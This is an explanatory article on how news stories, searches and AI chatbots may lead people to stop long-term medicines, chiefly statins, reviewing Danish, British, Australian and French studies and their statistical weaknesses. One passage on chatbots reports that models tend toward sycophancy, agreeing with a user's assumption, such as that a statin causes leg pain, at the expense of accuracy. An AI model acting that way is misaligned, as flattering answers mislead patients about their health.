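# AI chatbots and the effect of news and online content on stopping medicines

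## What does it mean to stop a medicine because of something read or heard?

Many medicines for long-term conditions work only if people keep taking them for years. Statins, the best-known example, lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but people taking them usually feel no different. People stop such medicines for many reasons, including cost, side effects and something they read or heard. Researchers have looked for this last effect after critical news stories about statins in Denmark, the United Kingdom and several other countries. People can now also ask a chatbot about their doubts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in conversation and are built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text.

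People often stop medicines for reasons unrelated to news or chatbots, and any effect of those sources adds to this. Horne, Chapman and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Understanding Patients’ Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions* that people do not take about half of the medicines prescribed for long-term conditions as directed. For statins, *Non-adherence to Statin Treatment*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies and nearly 6 million people, in which only 62.4% had enough tablets to cover at least 80% of the time over a median of two years.

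### Not starting, missing doses and stopping

Nonadherence means not taking a medicine as agreed with the prescriber, which covers very different behaviors. In *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications*, Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues (2012) reviewed 146 papers and found more than ten terms, often with conflicting meanings. They proposed a replacement scheme that describes a patient's treatment over time. Initiation is the first dose. Implementation is how closely the doses a person takes match the prescription, from the first dose to the last. Discontinuation is when the person misses a dose and takes no more after it, and persistence is the length of time before that happens. So someone who forgets her tablet most weekends is nonadherent but has not discontinued the medicine.

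Many patients never start a medicine they have been prescribed. In American studies reviewed by Cooke and Robertson (2024) in *Initial non-adherence to lipid-lowering medication*, between 10% and 18.2% of patients never collected a new cholesterol drug. Patients who do collect a drug may still not take it. In one survey of 173 people who had not started their statin, 42.8% had picked up the tablets but never taken one.

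Stopping a medicine can be the right decision. Deprescribing is the planned, supervised stopping of a medicine whose benefit no longer justifies its use, as when a doctor takes a very frail patient off a preventive drug.

Horne and colleagues also separate unintentional from intentional nonadherence. It is unintentional when the patient wants to take the medicine but forgets, cannot afford it or has misunderstood the instructions, and intentional when the patient decides not to take it. Information mostly affects intentional nonadherence, though confusing advice can also lead patients to take the wrong dose unintentionally.

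### Weighing need against worry

The usual account of that decision is the necessity-concerns framework, in which people weigh how much they think they need a medicine against how much it worries them. For example, a doctor might prescribe a statin after a routine blood test to a 62-year-old woman who has never had heart trouble. She can't feel the tablets working, so her sense of needing them rests on what her doctor said. She weighs that need against her worries, perhaps about muscle pain or about taking any drug for the rest of her life. Reading that statins do little for people like her would weaken her sense of need, and reading that they damage muscles would increase her worry. Either could be enough to make her stop, and she would be reasoning sensibly from what she had read, whether or not it was true.

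Her doubts would be common. Wouters, Van Dijk and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Statin Non-Adherence*, surveyed 229 Dutch patients who were taking a statin or had recently taken one. About 40% did not agree that they needed it, 57% did not know how it worked, and 35% worried about muscle pain or cramps.

Researchers mostly report the strength of such links as odds ratios. If 10 out of 100 people in one group stop a drug, the odds of stopping are 10 to 90, or 0.11. If 20 out of 100 stop in another group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.11 gives an odds ratio of about 2.25. Only twice as many people stopped, so an odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. The gap is smaller when the difference is small. If 11 people in 100 stop instead of 10, the number stopping is 1.1 times as high and the odds ratio is 1.11. Odds ratios usually come with a 95% confidence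 interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, so if the range includes 1, there may be no difference.

Horne and colleagues pooled 94 studies, with 25,072 patients, that compared answers to a standard questionnaire about medicines with some measure of adherence. The odds of adherence were 1.7 times as high for each standard deviation increase in patients' perceived need for their medicine, and half as high for each standard deviation increase in their concerns about it. A standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average patient's score and a score higher than those of five in six patients.

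There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Most of the studies measured beliefs and behavior at the same time, so some patients may have lapsed first and formed these beliefs afterwards, though the minority of studies that followed patients over time got similar results. The link with concern was also weaker when researchers measured adherence with pharmacy records, electronic monitors or blood tests (odds ratio 0.73) than when patients reported their own (0.49). Only two of the studies dealt specifically with high cholesterol, and their pooled odds ratio for concern had an interval from 0.12 to 2.92, which gives almost no information.

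The Dutch statin study has the same weakness. Each extra side effect that a patient worried about multiplied the odds of intentional nonadherence by 1.90, and each practical problem, such as trouble with the packaging, multiplied the odds of unintentional nonadherence by 1.54. Neither link appeared in the pharmacy's refill data. The framework seems good at describing how people explain their decisions but less reliable for predicting what they do.

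### Three routes from information to stopping

What people read or hear can make a medicine seem less beneficial without mentioning any danger. In *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk*, Xie, Martin and Turchin (2025) reviewed the records of patients who had declined statins. The most common reason, in 51.5% of cases, was that the patient preferred to change diet or habits instead.

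It can also raise the fear of harm. In the survey of 173 non-starters, the two motives were almost equally common: 27.2% were mainly worried about side effects and 26.6% wanted to try diet and exercise first. But among those who already had cardiovascular disease, 51% named side effects. Presumably people find it hard to doubt that they need a heart drug after a heart attack, so fear is the more likely reason to refuse one.

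The remaining route is the nocebo effect, a real symptom caused by expecting harm from a treatment rather than by the treatment's chemistry. Zachariah, Kakooza and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention*, list expectation, anxiety and negative media messages among the things that can shape the symptoms people notice on statins, and trials with dummy tablets have tested the idea directly. The woman of 62 might read about muscle pain, feel stiff after a day in the garden and blame the statin. If she then stops taking it, she will tell her doctor that she had side effects. She will probably not mention the article, so a survey of reasons for stopping would miss its influence.

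Worry about side effects can also affect adherence without symptoms. In the Dutch study, intentional nonadherence was linked to the number of side effects patients worried about, but showed no clear link to the number they had felt (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.71 to 1.23). With 229 patients, this evidence is only suggestive.

### How studies detect stopping

The simplest way to find out whether people are taking a medicine is to ask them. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) examined 314 recent studies, of which 72% used questionnaires and 22% used pharmacy data. Questionnaires can show why people missed a dose, but they depend on memory and honesty. In a 2022 study of stroke patients, *Self-reported medication adherence and pharmacy refill adherence among persons with ischemic stroke*, a fifth of those classed as adherent from their own reports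 were nonadherent according to their refill records.

Pharmacy and prescription records cover whole populations at low cost and don't rely on people's memory. However, they show only that people collected their tablets, not that they took them. In one study in Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao's review, adherence was 97.8% according to refill records but 42.7% according to electronic monitoring of the same patients.

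To identify people who have stopped a medicine, researchers estimate when a patient's tablets should have run out. If the patient gets no new supply within a set number of days after that, they count the patient as having discontinued. Researchers choose how long to wait, and Menditto, Cahir and colleagues (2021), in *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance*, found that the wait ranged from 15 to 120 days. A short wait wrongly includes people who still have a few boxes left, while a long one misses people who stopped for two months and then restarted. Danish researchers working from pharmacy purchases have used a simpler test called early discontinuation, which means no second purchase within six months of the first. This test doesn't detect people who stop later, such as in the fifth year.

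People who stop a medicine often restart it later. Vinogradova, Coupland and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuation and restarting in patients on statin treatment*, followed 431,023 people in the UK who had started a statin without having heart disease. Over a median of 137 weeks, 47% had a gap of at least 90 days, but 72% of those later restarted. About 13% of the whole group had stopped and not returned by the end of the study. Dylik, Musiał and colleagues (2026), in *The Statin Paradox*, give 47% as the top of their range for stopping within the first year. This looks like the same number, but the UK study measured it over a median of more than two and a half years.

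Some people who seem to stop a medicine have only switched to another. A 2026 paper on software for analyzing prescription records, *DrugUtilisation*, tracked new users of simvastatin, a common statin, in the UK, the Netherlands and Estonia. Within a year of a course ending, 42% to 47% had restarted simvastatin, 10% to 18% had switched to another cholesterol drug, and 35% to 40% were taking neither.

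The records also often lack a reason for stopping. *Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* (2025) found no explanation in the notes for 62% of the statins that older patients with several illnesses had stopped. A statin that a doctor carefully deprescribed can therefore look the same in the records as one that a patient stopped because of a headline.

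To link a change in the rate of stopping to a news story, researchers usually use an interrupted time series, checking whether the trend jumps or changes slope after an event on a known date. For example, if 5.0% of statin users stop in January, 5.1% in February, and so on, rising by 0.1 percentage points each month, the trend predicts 5.6% for July. If a television program criticizing statins airs at the end of June and 6.1% stop in July, the estimated effect is the extra 0.5 percentage points.

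Something else that summer might have caused the change, so researchers add a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. If the share of people stopping their glaucoma drugs also jumps by half a percentage point in July, a program about statins is probably not the cause. Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, made this comparison in British records, counting a 28-day gap as stopping. They also reran the analysis with a false date a year too early, when no jump should have appeared.

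Even when a result is clear, the records do not show which patients saw the coverage. They also do not separate the effect of the news from the effect of what people did next. Matthews and colleagues ended their period of heavy coverage in March 2014 because Google searches for "statin side effects" peaked then, so any effect they measured includes both reading the news and searching online.

### News, search, feeds and chatbots

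News reaches many people with the same story within a few days, so researchers know roughly when people saw it. A search starts with the reader's own question and returns a list of pages to choose from, so a worried person can easily choose the worrying ones. Dylik and colleagues cite a survey in which 26% of statin users had looked for information about the drugs online. In another of their sources, 37% of 180 patients had heard something negative about statins, and 95% of those traced it to the media. Dylik and colleagues caution that several studies in this group had a high risk of bias.

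On social media, someone who has never questioned taking her tablets may come across a video about them without searching for it, because software predicted that she would watch it.

A chatbot gives one reply, and the user's wording and earlier messages shape it. A user who asks "Why is my statin making my legs ache?" has assumed that the statin is the cause, while "How often do statins cause leg pain?" leaves that open. The first wording is riskier because models tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. But a chatbot can also ask whether the person has had a heart attack before it answers, which a newspaper article cannot do. AI summaries in search results fall between chatbots and news or other online content. They put a single machine-written answer above the list of links, where people who may only have meant to search will see it.

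Private conversations with chatbots have no broadcast date and no shared text, so their effect is hard to study with an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after a known date. Evidence about chatbots has to come from other kinds of study.

Chatbots could lead more people to stop their medicines than news and search alone would. They could also leave the total about the same but change who stops and when, perhaps spreading the decisions over time instead of clustering them after a broadcast. Or they could reduce the total, if someone who would have quit over a headline asks a chatbot first, learns that serious muscle damage is rare, and keeps taking the medicine or calls the doctor. The effect may differ between drugs, and a reduction would not be good for everyone, since some of the people asking would do better to stop their medicine under supervision.

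## Did critical news stories make Danes stop their statins?

Danish pharmacies record every prescription they fill under the buyer's civil registration number, so researchers can see who started a statin and who came back for more. Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015), in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, combined these records with an archive of Danish news. They found that new users were slightly more likely to stop early when more of the coverage was critical, but it is not clear that the news caused this.

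### How the researchers measured exposure to news

The study covered 674,900 people aged 40 or over who started a statin between 1995 and 2010. Nielsen and Nordestgaard excluded people who had already used another cholesterol drug, people whose first purchase was more than 120 tablets, and anyone who died or emigrated within six months. Of the 674,900 people included, 91,551 (13.6%) counted as stopping early because they made no second purchase within six months.

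The news stories came from Infomedia, an archive of Danish newspapers, magazines, radio, television and websites. A search for "statin", or for the Danish words for cholesterol and medicine together, found 1,931 stories. Nielsen read them all without seeing any patient data, and discussed doubtful cases with Nordestgaard. They graded 110 stories as negative, 1,090 as neutral and 731 as positive. Another reader might have graded some stories differently, and with only 110 negative stories, a few different grades could affect the results.

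A conflict of interest could also have influenced the grading. HuffPost UK reported that Kailash Chand, then deputy chairman of the British Medical Association but speaking personally, called the study biased because Nordestgaard had taken consultancy and lecture fees from several statin makers. Nordestgaard replied that most statins were by then off patent and made by generic companies with which he had no connection. The authors' hospital department paid for the study.

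For each patient, the researchers added up the stories published in the six months after the first purchase. They weighted each story by the share of the Danish population that read, watched or listened to the outlet. They counted a regional outlet's stories only for patients living in its region. A story in a newspaper read by 10% of Danes added 0.1 to a patient's exposure, and a total of 1 equals one story reaching the whole country.

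This measures what was in the news around a patient, not what the patient read. It also counts stories that came too late to matter, so someone who bought 30 tablets and stopped taking them in the second month counts as exposed to a critical story published in the fifth. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller.

### How many people the stories could account for

The odds ratio for early discontinuation was 1.09 for negative stories (95% interval 1.06 to 1.12) and 0.92 for positive ones (0.90 to 0.94), after adjustment for age, sex, earlier illness, dose, calendar year and several other factors. Neutral stories were not linked to early discontinuation. For comparison, the odds ratio was 1.13 for living in a large city, 1.67 for not being of Danish descent and 0.73 for already having cardiovascular disease.

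An odds ratio of 1.09 is a small increase. If 13.6% of new users stop early, the odds of stopping are 0.157. Multiplying by 1.09 gives 0.171, which means 14.6% stop, or one extra person in every 100.

That extra person seems to correspond to a full unit of exposure, and most people had far less. Nielsen and Nordestgaard estimated that negative stories accounted for 1.3% of early discontinuation. This figure is a population attributable risk, the share of cases that would not have happened without the exposure, assuming the exposure caused them. The standard formula is f(RR − 1) / (1 + f(RR − 1)), where f is how common the exposure is and RR is the relative risk. The researchers used the odds ratio for RR. With an odds ratio of 1.09, a result of 1.3% implies an average exposure of about 0.15, as if one critical story had reached 15% of the country.

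The formula printed in the paper omits the "− 1", which looks like a misprint. About 31% of the patients already had cardiovascular disease. With that share and an odds ratio of 0.73, the standard formula gives −9.2%, close to the reported −9.3%, while the printed version would give about +19%.

News reports misstated these numbers. HuffPost UK wrote that every negative story raised the risk of stopping by 9%, which would be true only of a story that reached everyone. Seaman (2015), in the Reuters Health report *Negative news about statins tied to people quitting the pills*, described the 1.3% as the increase in a person's risk after exposure to negative stories, but it is a share of all early discontinuation.

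Of the 91,551 people, 1.3% is about 1,200 over 16 years, or 75 a year. The same calculation for positive stories gives −5.3%, so without them about 4,900 more people would have stopped. If both links are causal, positive stories kept more Danes on statins than critical stories led to stop. Volunteer statisticians writing for the Science Media Centre, a British organization that helps journalists cover science, made the same point and suggested a headline about the benefits of positive stories instead.

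Negative stories also explain very little of the long-term rise in early discontinuation, which tripled from 6% of new users in 1995 to 18% in 2010. Averaged over the whole period, the stories account for less than 0.2 percentage points of the early discontinuation rate. Even if everyone who started statins in 2010 had a full unit of exposure, about seven times the average, the stories would explain only about 1.2 points of the 12-point rise.

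Much of the rise more likely came from doctors prescribing statins to healthier people. The share of Danes over 40 taking them grew from under 1% to 11% as guidelines expanded from heart attack survivors to people who were only at higher risk. In the study, 15% of new users without cardiovascular disease stopped early, compared with 10% of those who had it. But even after adjustment for this, the odds of stopping early rose by 4% with each calendar year, for reasons that are not clear from the data.

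### Did people stop other medicines too?

Nielsen and Nordestgaard also tested whether statin news was linked to stopping two other treatments that some of the same people took, blood-pressure drugs and insulin. They found no link between statin news and stopping insulin early, whether the news was negative, neutral or positive. But negative statin news was linked to stopping blood-pressure drugs early, with an odds ratio of 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21).

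This could be a spillover. Doctors often prescribe statins and blood-pressure drugs to the same people for the same purpose, and neither makes most patients feel better. Someone who reads that doctors have oversold statins might reasonably start to doubt the other tablets. Insulin is different, because many people who stop it soon become seriously ill.

The other possibility is confounding, where something else changed at the same time and affected early stopping of both kinds of drug. For example, if doctors spent one year prescribing more preventive drugs to patients who were only half convinced, early stopping would rise for both statins and blood-pressure drugs. If critical stories happened to be common that year, they would seem to be the cause. Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School, whom Seaman quoted, cited the blood-pressure result as a reason to doubt the study. He accepted that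 media accounts probably influence patients' behaviour, but called the simple association "problematic".

The results give Avorn's objection some support. If distrust of statins had spread to other drugs, we would expect a larger effect on statins, but the odds ratio was higher for blood-pressure drugs. The intervals for the two odds ratios overlap slightly, so chance could explain why it was higher.

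The insulin result does little to settle the question. Only 2,550 people stopped insulin early, compared with 63,538 who stopped blood-pressure drugs. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the insulin estimate could be off by more than 25% in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an odds ratio of 1.15. Insulin is also so hard to give up that its use might not change even if there were a general change in prescribing or attitudes. A better comparison would have been a drug unrelated to the heart that people can easily stop.

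The study's design makes confounding hard to rule out. As the Science Media Centre's statisticians explained, people who started a statin on the same date had nearly the same measured exposure, whatever they read, so anything else that changed over time could distort the comparison. The researchers adjusted for a steady trend across the years, but the statisticians doubted that this was enough because the stories bunched together towards the end of the period. The study also has far fewer distinct levels of exposure than patients (674,900), so its narrow confidence intervals probably overstate how precise the results are.

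Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology, was more favorable in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Danish study investigating negative news stories about statins*. He thought the assumptions needed to blame the stories were reasonable, but noted that even very small effects can be statistically significant in such a large study.

The result for positive stories is more convincing in one way. These stories were linked to less early stopping of statins but had no link with stopping blood-pressure drugs, as expected if they affected only the drug they were about.

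### The tabloid article of July 2008

Another Danish study, *Pattern of statin use changes following media coverage of its side effects* (Kriegbaum, Liisberg and Wallach-Kildemoes, 2017), avoids some of these problems by looking at a single event. On July 23, 2008, the tabloid *BT* published an article about the side effects of statins, and the Danish Medicines Agency then received many more reports of them. The researchers compared people who bought a statin in the first half of 2008 with people who bought one in the first half of 2007. They counted anyone who bought none from August to December that year as having stopped. Using the same months in both years keeps seasonal changes, such as the drop in purchases during the July holidays, from distorting the comparison.

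Among new users, the share who stopped rose from 16.9% in 2007 to 22.4% in 2008. Among long-term users, it rose by about 3 percentage points, to 10.3%. The increase also depended on why people were taking the drug.

| Likely reason for taking a statin | Rise among long-term users (percentage points) | Rise among new users (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol or high blood pressure only | 3.54 | 6.10 |
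| Possible artery disease, not covered by guidelines | 3.24 | 7.05 |
| Stroke, narrowed leg arteries or heart disease without a heart attack | 2.77 | 4.04 |
| Diabetes | 2.34 | 3.39 |
| Earlier heart attack | 1.98 | 1.49 |

People who had had a heart attack reacted least, which fits the idea that people who feel a stronger need for a medicine are less swayed by worrying news. Kriegbaum and colleagues concluded that new users were more sensitive than long-term users. Stopping did rise by more percentage points among new users, but they stop more often in any year. In relative terms, the two groups reacted about equally, with odds ratios of roughly 1.42 for new users and 1.45 for long-term users.

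Unlike in the earlier study, the share of people who stopped blood-pressure drugs barely changed, from 5.75% in 2007 to 5.65% in 2008. This makes it less likely that the financial crisis of late 2008 caused the rise for statins, since people short of money would probably have cut back on both drugs. It also counts against spillover. Many people who buy blood-pressure drugs don't take statins, which would dilute any effect. But if even a third of them did, and they dropped both drugs at the same rate, the share stopping would have risen by about a percentage point. Together, the two studies suggest that something other than the news explains at least part of the blood-pressure result in Nielsen and Nordestgaard's data.

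The two studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. If the increases that Kriegbaum and colleagues found applied to everyone taking a statin in 2008, about 13,000 extra people stopped within five months. About 2,300 of them were new users, nearly twice as many as can be attributed to all negative stories over 16 years using Nielsen and Nordestgaard's figures.

The *BT* article may have been unusually influential. Nielsen and Nordestgaard's method gives every negative story the same weight per reader, so an alarming article counts the same as a mildly critical one with the same audience. The method also leaves out people who heard about a story from a friend.

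But the larger estimate is probably too high. It treats the whole increase between 2007 and 2008 as the effect of one article. Kriegbaum and colleagues found no shift in policy and no major change in prices. But unlike Matthews and colleagues in the UK, they did not track stopping month by month, so they cannot show that the rise began in late July. Early discontinuation was already increasing by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year, which might explain about 1 point of the 5.5-point rise among new users. Some of those who stopped will also have restarted later.

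The rate stayed high in 2009, at 9.4% for long-term users and 20.5% for new ones. The article may have had a lasting effect, or new coverage may have kept people worried, since Danish outlets ran about 400 statin stories that year. Another possibility is that something else changed permanently in 2008.

Surveys of Danes have done little to clarify whether news stories made people stop their statins. *Livet på statiner* ("Life on statins"), a University of Copenhagen booklet on the university's statin research, reports that one in five Danes feel confused by media coverage of the drugs. But *Medication non-adherence and uncertainty* (2018), a survey from the same research program, found no clear relationship between looking for information and statin nonadherence. This does not contradict the registry studies, because looking for information is different from coming across a frightening headline.

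The 2008 article probably led some Danes to stop their statins. The rise in stopping was large, affected statins but not blood-pressure drugs, and was smallest among the people most at risk from stopping. The evidence that ordinary critical coverage has a steady effect is weaker, and any such effect is small.

### Did stopping lead to heart attacks?

Nielsen and Nordestgaard also followed people who stopped. They matched 84,800 early stoppers with 424,000 people who had continued, by age, sex, ethnicity, starting year, earlier illness, and type and dose of statin. After ten years, 9.9% of the early stoppers had had a heart attack, compared with 8.0% of the others, and 10.6% had died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 9.5%. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events happen in two groups, was 1.26 for heart attacks (1.21 to 1.30) and 1.18 for cardiovascular death (1.14 to 1.23).

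Randomized trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks, so stopping them probably explains some of this difference. But people who keep taking a preventive medicine tend to look after themselves in other ways too, which researchers call the healthy-adherer effect. In trials, even people who take dummy tablets die less often if they take them regularly.

Dormuth, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents*, showed how large this effect can be. They followed 141,086 people in British Columbia who had started a statin without known heart disease or diabetes, and compared those who collected at least 120 days' supply in the first year with those who collected less. The more adherent group had fewer heart attacks (hazard ratio 0.72), but also fewer car accidents (0.75), workplace accidents (0.77) and dental problems (0.76), and went for more screening tests.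 Statins do not plausibly prevent car accidents, so that gap must mostly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

Inverting the Canadian result to match the Danish comparison gives the less adherent patients 1.33 times the rate of car accidents, a bigger difference than the Danish hazard ratio of 1.26 for heart attacks. The two studies defined their groups differently and the Danish researchers matched their patients closely, so this does not show that the whole Danish difference is spurious. But a bias of this size could produce the Danish heart attack result on its own.

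Avorn, who had helped document this problem, also raised it. In *The Association between Statin use and Outcomes*, Patrick, Shrank, Avorn and colleagues studied older people in two state-run American drug programs. Those who kept taking their statins had slightly fewer health problems that statins should not affect (hazard ratio 0.93, 0.88 to 0.99).

Nielsen and Nordestgaard looked for the same bias by counting traffic deaths. Early stoppers tended to die in traffic more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). There were only 216 such deaths, of which about 36 would have been among early stoppers if the risk were equal. That is too few to reliably detect a gap as large as the Canadian one. Nielsen and Nordestgaard treated the tendency as a sign of a possible healthy-adherer effect.

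The strength of the bias varies. Bijlsma, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality*, followed 49,688 statin users in the Netherlands. In their simpler analysis, full adherence was associated with 30% lower cardiovascular mortality but showed no clear link with deaths from lung and hormonal diseases (hazard ratio 0.93, 0.79 to 1.09), which suggests little bias. When they adjusted for many more factors, adherence also seemed to protect against those unrelated deaths (hazard ratio 0.68), so the extra adjustment had apparently introduced bias. They would have preferred to check for bias using deaths from accidents and violence, but judged that there were too few, at about 100.

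Halili, Eroglu and colleagues (2025), in *Statin use for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease among apparently healthy adults*, found that among 151,791 healthy Danes, those with high adherence had fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those with low adherence (hazard ratio 0.66). This agrees with the earlier result, but the study has the same difficulty because it compares people who chose to keep taking their tablets with people who did not. A trial that randomly assigned people to continue or stop would avoid the problem.

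Nordestgaard said in the American College of Cardiology's *Negative Statin News May be Associated With Early Discontinuation, CVD Mortality* that negative stories explained 2% of the heart attacks associated with stopping statins early, not 2% of all heart attacks.

The figure appears to come from multiplying the logarithms of the two effects, 1.09 (0.086) and 1.26 (0.231). The product is 0.020, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.02. But this treats the news as if it made nearly nine more people in every 100 stop, when an odds ratio of 1.09 means about one more. With that correction, a negative story that reached the whole country would raise new users' rate of heart attacks by about 0.25%, not 2%.

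If negative stories made 1,200 people stop their statins, and stopping led to 1.9 extra heart attacks per 100 people over ten years, they would have about 23 extra heart attacks in that time. The true number would be lower if the people who stopped already had less healthy habits, and higher if the *BT* article alone made thousands stop.

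## Do other countries and other medicines show the same pattern?

More people also stopped taking statins after critical coverage in the UK, Australia and France. The British and Australian studies tracked how many people stopped by month or by week, so they show when the number rose and how long the rise lasted. More people have stopped other medicines after news coverage too, but a regulator's warning or a new version of the tablet often came at the same time.

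### The British controversy of 2013 and 2014

In October 2013 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published two articles critical of statins. One suggested that the side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk of heart disease. National media coverage of the dispute peaked in March 2014. Matthews and colleagues used records from general practices covering about 6.9% of the UK population to compare the period before October 2013 with the year after March 2014. They left out the months in between, when the number of people who had heard about the dispute was still changing.

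The data included more than 14 million statin prescriptions. After the coverage, the odds that a patient did not renew a prescription within 28 days were higher than the earlier trend predicted. They were 1.11 times as high for people without cardiovascular disease (1.05 to 1.18) and 1.12 times as high for people with it (1.04 to 1.21).

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the impact of statins-related media coverage*, the statistician Kevin McConway explained that before the controversy, about 8 in 100 people without cardiovascular disease got no new prescription when the old one ran out, and this rose to about 9 afterwards. Among people with the disease, it rose from about 6 to about 7 in 100. McConway was convinced that the publicity had caused the change, but called the effects "pretty small".

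Small increases add up, though, because a patient's prescription runs out several times a year. Matthews and colleagues estimated that 218,971 extra people across the UK stopped taking statins in the six months after the coverage. That is about 2% of the roughly 10 million people there who, judging from their sample, took a statin at some point during the study.

The coverage did not seem to put people off starting a statin. The odds ratio for starting was 0.99 (0.87 to 1.13) for people with a high risk score and 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) for people who had just had a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. But the first figure includes only people whose doctor had calculated their risk, and doctors recorded fewer risk scores after the coverage (odds ratio 0.85, 0.78 to 0.93). Some people may never have started a statin because they avoided the assessment or because doctors raised the subject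 less often, and the study would miss them.

Both of the study's checks were consistent with the news being responsible. The researchers compared statins with glaucoma drugs because people also take those for years to prevent future harm, and doctors prescribe them about as often. They found no evidence of a change in glaucoma prescriptions. When they repeated the analysis as if the coverage had happened a year earlier, the odds ratios for stopping statins were 1.01 and 1.00.

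These checks make a general change in prescribing an unlikely explanation, but they can't exclude something else that affected only statins. One possibility is a July 2014 guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment. The guideline lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should offer a statin from 20% to 10%. It came in the middle of the six months when stopping was high, and Matthews and colleagues thought the plans for it had probably intensified the media coverage. Wider eligibility seems unlikely to have made existing users stop, but it may have prolonged the controversy.

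The researchers looked at how long the effect lasted only after seeing that it seemed temporary. When they split the following year in two, they found extra stopping in the first six months and none in the second. In another version of their model, the odds of stopping started 19% higher for people without cardiovascular disease and 25% higher for people with it, then fell by about 2% a month. At that rate the effect would take most of a year to disappear, so "six months" is approximate.

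### The estimate of extra heart attacks and strokes

To estimate the harm, Matthews and colleagues assumed that the people who stopped had an average 20% risk of a cardiovascular event over ten years, and that statins would have cut this risk by 19%. For 218,971 people, that gives about 8,300 extra events. Some of these people would have stopped or died within ten years anyway. Allowing for this, the estimate is 6,372 if nobody restarted, or 2,173 if 66% restarted within a year and lost no protection.

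The 66% comes from an earlier study of patients who had stopped statins without having a statin-related side effect. People who stop because a newspaper story frightened them might be less willing to restart, or more willing once they have forgotten it.

Rory Collins, an Oxford professor who has run large statin trials, cited the estimate when he called on the *BMJ* to retract its articles. Collins, who declared research grants from statin makers, said that 2,000 to 6,000 people would suffer "life-threatening or fatal heart attacks and strokes". His claim goes further than the study, which refers only to cardiovascular events. McConway pointed out that British hospitals treat people for cardiovascular disease about 1.7 million times a year, so a few thousand extra events over a decade would barely change the total.

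Vos (2016), in *Re*, a response in the *BMJ*, objected from the other direction that the study ignored the harms of statins, left out deaths and counted milder problems such as angina. Vos calculated that there would be one extra event a year for every 344 people who stopped. The arithmetic is right for the higher estimate, though over ten years it comes to one extra event for every 34 people.

The objection about harms is fair. Matthews and colleagues acknowledged that they had not counted any benefits of stopping, so their figure is the harm from stopping rather than the net effect. Someone whose statin really did cause muscle pain, for example, benefited from stopping. The records also don't show how many of these people understood the risk and accepted it.

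### A television program in Australia

The Australian study has a more precise starting date. On October 24 and 31, 2013, *Catalyst*, a science program on the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), questioned the link between cholesterol and heart disease and suggested that statins do less good and more harm than people had been told. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each part. The ABC later withdrew the program, mainly for breaching its impartiality standards.

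*The crux of the matter* (Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues, 2015) studied pharmacy records for 191,833 statin users who qualified for cheaper medicines, mostly because they were old, ill or on low incomes. Their average age was 72. It usually counted people as having stopped if they collected no statin for 105 days, a much stricter test than the British one.

In the week of the first broadcast, the number of people who stopped was 28.8% higher than expected (15.4% to 43.7%). This excess then shrank by 9% a week and was negligible after 18 weeks. The increase averaged about 14% over the 18 weeks, close to the British result. The 28.8% figure is much larger because it covers only the peak week.

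Schaffer and colleagues estimated that an extra 28,784 Australians stopped taking statins, a little over 1% of users. They may have underestimated the total because their sample left out younger and healthier Australians, who are probably more likely to stop.

For comparison, they used stomach-acid drugs called proton pump inhibitors, which similar people take and which the program gave no reason to stop. Sales of these drugs did not change after the broadcast (0.08%, interval −1.53% to 1.71%), and neither did the number of people who stopped them. Nielsen and Nordestgaard's Danish study had no control like this.

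Statin sales, however, fell by 2.6% and were still down eight months later, when the data ended. This does not conflict with the extra stopping lasting no more than 18 weeks, because people who stopped during that time may not have restarted. Similarly, the British finding of no excess stopping after six months doesn't show that anyone restarted.

Sales fell by the equivalent of 60,897 people no longer buying a statin, more than twice the estimated number of extra people who stopped. The rest of the drop presumably came from people who never started or who took their tablets less regularly.

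Schaffer and colleagues also found an earlier drop that they had not been looking for. Sales fell by about 2% from March 2012, when a news story linked statins to diabetes and dementia, and took a year to recover. This is weaker evidence than a test with a date chosen in advance, because researchers who notice a dip can often find a news story to match it.

### France and Turkey

France had its own controversy over the value of statins in early 2013. That March, Saib, Sabbah and colleagues questioned 142 patients for *Evaluation of the impact of the recent controversy over statins in France* (2013). Nine patients without cardiovascular disease (24.3% of that group) intended to stop taking statins, as did nine with it (8.6%). The researchers projected 4,992 major cardiovascular events a year in France, including 1,159 deaths, if patients across the country stopped at the same rates. The intentions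 of 18 people are weak evidence for a national projection.

*Polémique sur les statines* ("Controversy over statins"), in the trade newspaper Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, gives better evidence because it reports data on patients who actually stopped. In 2013, 19.4% of low-risk patients stopped statins, up 53% (about 6.7 percentage points) from 2012. Among moderate-risk patients, 11.6% stopped, up 40% (about 3.3 points), and among high-risk patients, 7.4% stopped, up 25% (about 1.5 points). Comparing two years can't separate the controversy's effect from that of anything else that changed between them. The researchers also said they could not establish a direct link with a rise in deaths after February 2013.

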